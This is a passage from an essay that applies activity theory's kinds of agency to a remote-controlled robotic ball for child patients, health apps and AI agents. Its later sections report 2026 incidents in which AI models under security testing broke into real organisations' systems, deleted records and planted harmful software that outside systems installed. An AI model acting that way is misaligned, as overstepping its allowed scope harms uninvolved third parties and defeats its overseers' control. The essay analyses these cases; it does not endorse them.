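They tested the idea with Fizzy, a robotic ball in a soft shell, meant to get young hospital patients moving. Fizzy wiggles to invite a child to play, rolls away so the child will follow, shakes when someone picks it up and vibrates when someone strokes it. Eight children aged three to six played with it in a hospital for children with cancer, in sessions of about half an hour. The ball could not yet do any of this by itself, so a researcher steered it with a remote control hidden in his hand, without the families knowing.

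The children treated Fizzy in three ways, often switching within moments. They examined it as a thing, used it as a tool for football or for bowling at plastic cups, and cared for it as a creature. Six-year-old David warned his father that the ball would cry after he dropped it, and then sang it a lullaby. Tina, who was four, followed it round the room asking where it was going, and her father said she had not been so active for three days. That is encouraging, but the researchers ran no comparison sessions with an ordinary ball, so some of the effect may have come from a visitor bringing a new toy.

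Rozendaal and colleagues matched these three ways of treating the ball to the three kinds of agency. As a thing, Fizzy has conditional agency, and as a tool, it has delegated agency. As a creature, it only appears to have need-based agency, and that appearance ends when the child loses interest and puts it aside. On this reading, an object treated as a partner fits the 2006 scheme because its independence exists only in how people see it.

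The 2006 and 2019 schemes do not match exactly, because the first classifies an action by whose needs and intentions lie behind it and the second by how it looks to the person watching. When Fizzy rolled away from Tina, it was carrying out its designers' intention that children chase it, which is delegated agency in the 2006 scheme. But Tina spoke to it as a creature at that moment, so the 2019 scheme can classify the same action differently.

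The lamp is a harder test of partnership because it can act against its owner's wishes. Suppose she wants to read at midnight and the lamp will not brighten. In the scheme's terms, her conflict is with the designer, or with her own decision that afternoon to get more sleep, because the lamp has no wants of its own. Rozendaal and colleagues warned that people may feel patronised by an object that can take over. They also admitted that activity theory needed a richer account of agency, because researchers applying it to computers had not specifically discussed how an object could seem to be both a thing and a subject.

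### The people behind the machine

David also asked whether Fizzy moved by itself or by remote control. A man was controlling it with a joystick, and parents helped make it seem to have wishes of its own. When the ball shook, one father told his daughter that it wanted to escape. Later, another child's mother told the same girl that it wanted to be with her.

*Staging, Accommodating or Caring* (Stedtler, 2025) reviews the hidden work people do so that robots can function as agents, including making up for the robots' limitations. Nardi and the informatics researcher Hamid Ekbia had earlier studied a related problem. They coined the word "heteromation" for arrangements in which a computer system depends on cheap or unpaid human labor while others collect most of the profit. One example is people labeling images for a few cents per image to train image-recognition software.

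Kaptelinin continued to work on robots, and his Umeå University staff page lists papers from robotics conferences published in 2025 and 2026. He also applied activity theory to health apps, some of which use AI. In *Behavior change beyond intervention*, Kaptelinin, Kilic and Lindgren (2026) describe a change such as adopting a healthier lifestyle as the outcome of the "combined agencies" of healthcare professionals, technology designers and, most importantly, the people who are changing. The app is not on this list, which is consistent with the 2006 scheme. In that scheme, an app that reminds a man to walk after dinner is acting for its designers, his clinic or the man himself.

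### Three other accounts of AI agency

By 2025, technology companies were promoting "AI agents", systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. People who wrote about them disagreed on what made a system an agent.

One long-standing approach is to list what an agent can do. In 1995, eleven years before *Acting with Technology*, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required an agent to have four abilities: working without direct human intervention, interacting with others, responding to its surroundings and taking the initiative. Their list is still in use, and Rozendaal and colleagues relied on it in 2019. Some later writers treat agency as a matter of degree, and a 2023 paper from OpenAI calls that degree "agenticness".

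Such lists of abilities distinguish a thermostat from an AI system that can work alone all night, whereas Kaptelinin and Nardi's table puts both in the same row. The lists are more useful than the table for deciding how closely to supervise each machine. But they leave out who wanted the work done, and a system can gain every listed ability without acquiring any needs.

In 2025, Timaite and Castelle argued in *Agents without Agency* that something becomes an agent when others treat it as one and hold it answerable for what it does, so agency is not a property of an individual system. They examined six definitions from the 1990s for flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and plan behaviour and to foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, recognise its rights or hold it to its duties. All six definitions included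 some flexibility, but only one included any accountability. To show how far AI systems are from being agents in this sense, Timaite and Castelle asked whether anyone would give one a gift and expect something in return.

They share Kaptelinin and Nardi's dissatisfaction with actor-network theory, though they do not cite them. They complain that the theory fails to address power and accountability. But they go further than Kaptelinin and Nardi, who think a thing's nature still limits the kinds of agency it can have.

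The difference matters in Fizzy's case. Six-year-old Vanessa grew tired of fetching the ball and complained that it didn't listen, which is a kind of blame. Timaite and Castelle could reply that a child's complaint is not enough, since they expect people to hold an agent accountable consistently, by custom or by law. They also allow agency to extend across people and machines, so they could include the researcher with the remote control because he is answerable for the ball. Kaptelinin and Nardi would include him because the intentions were his. They answer David's question more directly, since the true answer didn't depend on how anyone treated the ball.

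In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) defends the older view that AI is a tool. She was responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said in a television interview that AI is an agent, not a tool. Margaryan thinks that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on it, and that machines cannot currently do this. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because this treats people and machines as equals. Her objection would also apply to Rozendaal and colleagues, although they said that people keep ultimate control of their objects.

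Margaryan does not name Kaptelinin or Nardi, but she describes a person who uses "AI tools to act on an object" in pursuit of her own goals, almost exactly as an activity theorist would. The main difference is that she makes readers choose between "agent" and "tool". Under the idea of delegated agency, a system can be both, since a tool may act on somebody's behalf while that person is asleep. Margaryan also says, reasonably, that AI should stay firmly under human control, but calling a system a tool does not ensure that anyone is controlling it.

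### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. It published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July. In September, it added a fourth incident and a longer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

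An outside partner built the tests, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run. One attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and deleted some of its records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

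Applying the 2006 scheme to these incidents goes beyond anything Kaptelinin and Nardi wrote, but the first step is easy. Anthropic told its models to break into a computer to find out how well they could do it, so a model had delegated agency when it attacked the practice machine. The deleted records and the harmful software were conditional agency, because nobody at Anthropic intended them and other people had to deal with them. Anna's spam filter likewise had delegated agency when it deleted the advertisements, and conditional agency when it then deleted the job offer.

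Unlike the filter, the models chose their own steps. Mythos 5 set out to open an account with the repository because this would help with the task, although nobody had asked it to. Nardi did not say whether delegated agency covers smaller goals that the agent works out for itself.

In Leontiev's terms, the model worked out goals for its actions, but the motive for the whole activity, to learn what the model could do, was Anthropic's. The goal of Leontiev's weapon-maker also differed from his motive, but he was hungry himself, whereas the model was working entirely for somebody else's purpose.

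### The volcano and the model

An obvious objection is that conditional agency groups very different things together. Both a volcano that buries a village and an AI system that breaks into a stranger's computer have it. Unlike lava, which flows downhill, the AI system Mythos 5 looked for another way when its first attempts failed.

Kaptelinin and Nardi's table distinguishes an AI agent from a volcano, which has no delegated agency, but not from a hammer that hits a thumb. The hammer also combines delegated and conditional agency, though it can't look for another way to reach a goal when the first attempt fails, as an AI agent can.

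The difference matters for prevention. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Such information would have no effect on a volcano. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger hints that it was on the real internet made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A scheme that describes both models' break-ins simply as unintended effects misses this contrast.

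The incidents are not, however, examples of a system with an independent agenda. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. The models exceeded the limits people had intended while pursuing a goal people had set. The objection would be stronger against a system that pursued a goal nobody had given it, because there would then be unintended effects but no delegated task.

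The best defence of the scheme is that it directs attention to the people who delegated the task, and in this case those people have many decisions to explain. The partner built an exercise with an open connection. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it puts on its public products, which is normal for such tests. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was rewarded for accepting failure on tasks that could not be completed legitimately. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it more usable. It now considers leaving out that training a mistake, although it could not find a single cause for the model's behaviour.

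Timaite and Castelle worry that talk of AI agency lets companies shift blame onto their models. Anthropic's description of its models' behaviour as "reckless" could have that effect, even though the company also admits its own errors. An analyst who starts from delegation is less likely to overlook the company's role.

But knowing who delegated a task is not enough to predict what a system will do with it. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside the simulation. Still, Anthropic gave them all the same task, so the difference must have come from the models. To explain it, an activity theorist would have to study how each model was likely to behave, as well as whose purposes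 it served.

### Could a trained goal be a need?

Developers train a model by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, which may produce tendencies they did not want. Anthropic reported that its models tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm, though no one had instructed them to. If such a tendency counted as a need, the models would have something closer to need-based agency.

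There is a serious case that an AI model could have needs. If organisations can have something like needs, as Nardi allowed, then being man-made and having no body does not rule a model out. A model also acquires its tendencies from human writing and from the tasks people train it on, much as people acquire cultural needs from those around them, and it carries these tendencies from one task to the next. If a need is whatever starts and sustains activity, a sufficiently stable trained goal might qualify.

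The opposite answer is that a need involves something at stake for whoever has it. A hungry man suffers if he finds no food, but a model that fails to find the secret is no worse off in any obvious way when the exercise ends. Organisations are a poor precedent on this view because their members do have something at stake, as when a university closes and its lecturers lose their jobs. Rozendaal and colleagues similarly said that their smart objects had no needs independent of other people.

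The second answer fits the 2026 incidents better. The models persisted at a task that Anthropic had given them. In one incident, a model broke into other systems only after it had tried to abandon the exercise and found that it could not, which is hard to reconcile with a need to finish. But this evidence concerns particular models in particular tests, and it does not show that artifacts can never have needs. If a model kept hunting for secrets after the exercise was over, when nobody wanted them any more, it would be much harder to say whose need it was serving.
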